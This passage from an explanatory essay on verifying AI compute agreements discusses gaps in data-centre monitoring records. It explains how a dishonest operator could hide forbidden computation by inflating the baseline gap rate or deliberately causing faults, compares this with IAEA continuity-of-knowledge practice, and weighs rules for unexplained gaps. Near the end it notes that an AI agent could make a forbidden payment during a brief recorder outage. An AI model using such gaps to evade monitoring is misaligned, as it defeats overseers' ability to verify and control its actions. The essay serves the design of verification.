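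Like the heartbeat calculation, this one assumes that gaps are independent, but real ones often aren't. *The Tethys Dataset* (2026), a collection of hourly readings from smart water meters, is missing 44% of its expected readings, and many meters have gaps at the same time. Faults can also cluster on particular machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. If each fault in the earlier example silenced ten recorders, the daily average could still be 100 gaps, but the daily total would vary much more. Detecting two extra gaps a day would then take 2,250 days, or more than six years. Counting each shared fault as one incident would reduce this problem, though a shared outage can hide deliberate gaps, as it can with heartbeats.

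The verifier also needs to know the normal rate of gaps. If it counted an average of 100 gaps a day over 100 days, its estimate of that rate would have a standard deviation of about one gap a day. A later increase of two gaps a day could then not reach three standard deviations, however long the verifier watched.

An operator could also inflate the normal rate before it had anything to hide. It might restart ten extra recorders a day while the verifier was measuring, so that the average was 110. Later, it could stop these restarts and use ten gaps a day for forbidden work. The total would still be 110, so the test would never detect a change. To prevent this, the verifier could require evidence of the cause of every gap from the first day, or set the normal rate using similar data centres that the operator doesn't control. The threefold variation in the table suggests that the second method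 would still allow a lot of cheating.

### Looking for the cause

Explaining most gaps makes the remaining ones much easier to investigate. If the verifier could confirm the causes of 99 out of 100 daily gaps, two deliberate ones a day would stand out in about four days instead of 225, provided the operator couldn't explain them away too.

Other records can help identify the cause of a gap. In the hotel network, when one sensor stops permanently and its neighbours continue, the sensor has probably failed. If many stop together, the fault is more likely in the gateway or its connection. Partial failures are harder to interpret. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) notes that monitoring software may continue to report on a server's working GPUs after another becomes inaccessible. The remaining readings look normal, so staff may dismiss the missing ones as a data problem.

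Operators of large clusters can often find the cause of a failure. Salpekar and colleagues listed the cause as unknown for only 7 of their 678 interruptions. They deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test a diagnostic tool, which identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. However, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that many faults give no clear signal of where they came from. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures showing that 5,948 of the 44,184 failures in ByteDance's system over three months, more than one in eight, were of this kind.

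These diagnoses come from the operator's own tools, so a verifier would need independent evidence, such as the failed part or a maintenance schedule submitted in advance. An operator can also cause a real fault on purpose, by unplugging a cable or wearing out a disk. An inspector who finds the broken part will learn how recording stopped, but not whether anyone intended it.

### What nuclear inspectors do when a camera fails

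The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, faces the same problem with its cameras and seals. Its inspectors measure the material, then seal or film it so that they don't have to measure it again on the next visit. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors can restore their knowledge by measuring the material again, which shows whether any is missing even if they don't know what caused the failure.

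Some things are difficult or impossible to measure again. In June 2022, Iran removed IAEA cameras from several sites, including workshops that made centrifuge parts. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuge stocks and could not restore it.

Computation poses a similar difficulty because a finished job may leave nothing to count. An inspector can examine the models still stored in a data centre, but the operator may have moved or deleted the one that matters. For nuclear material that is hard to remeasure, the IAEA can use two surveillance systems that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Using two recorders would also help with AI logs. If each is down for 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for about four minutes a month. They would need separate power supplies and network connections,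 and the operator should not be able to switch off both.

### Rules for unexplained gaps

An agreement needs to specify in advance what happens when nobody can explain a gap. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly warns against silently replacing missing readings with the last good values when monitoring data centres. The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule | What a dishonest operator could do | Cost to an honest operator |
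|---|---|---|
| Allow a fixed amount of gap time each month | Use the whole allowance for hidden work | A month of bad luck breaks the rule |
| Require a signed record of every restart | Give a false cause | Small |
| Inspect after a set number of gaps | Stop just below that number | Inspections after a run of ordinary faults |
| Count unexplained time as used computing quota | Use the gap, but pay for it from the quota | Some lost quota |

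A recorder should already carry the last number and log head into each new session. A signed restart record would add the times when recording stopped and resumed, along with a stated cause. The record can't prove the cause, but it prevents the operator from changing its account of the gap later.

Random inspections are harder to avoid than inspections after a set number of gaps. If inspectors examined 5% of gaps at random, an operator who created 59 deliberate gaps would have a 95% chance of having at least one of them inspected. The inspectors would still have to find evidence of what happened, and in a data centre with 100 gaps a day they would have five to investigate daily.

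Counting gaps as used quota removes the need to determine motive. If an agreement limits total computing, the verifier can assume that every affected chip ran at full speed throughout an unexplained gap, and deduct that amount from the operator's quota. For an honest operator, the deductions for ordinary faults would be very small. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 80 gaps a day, each affecting one eight-GPU server for half an hour. The deduction would be 320 GPU-hours out of a daily capacity of 2.4 million, or about 0.013%. For a six-hour failure across the whole site, the verifier would deduct 600,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of a day's capacity, which would give the operator a strong reason to install a second recorder.

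This is the best of the four rules for a limit on total computing, as long as the remaining quota covers the deduction. It doesn't work for a ban on particular actions, because an AI agent could make a forbidden payment during a gap of a few seconds. For those actions, the verifier needs a second record from another party, such as the bank, or a system that stops acting while the recorder is down.
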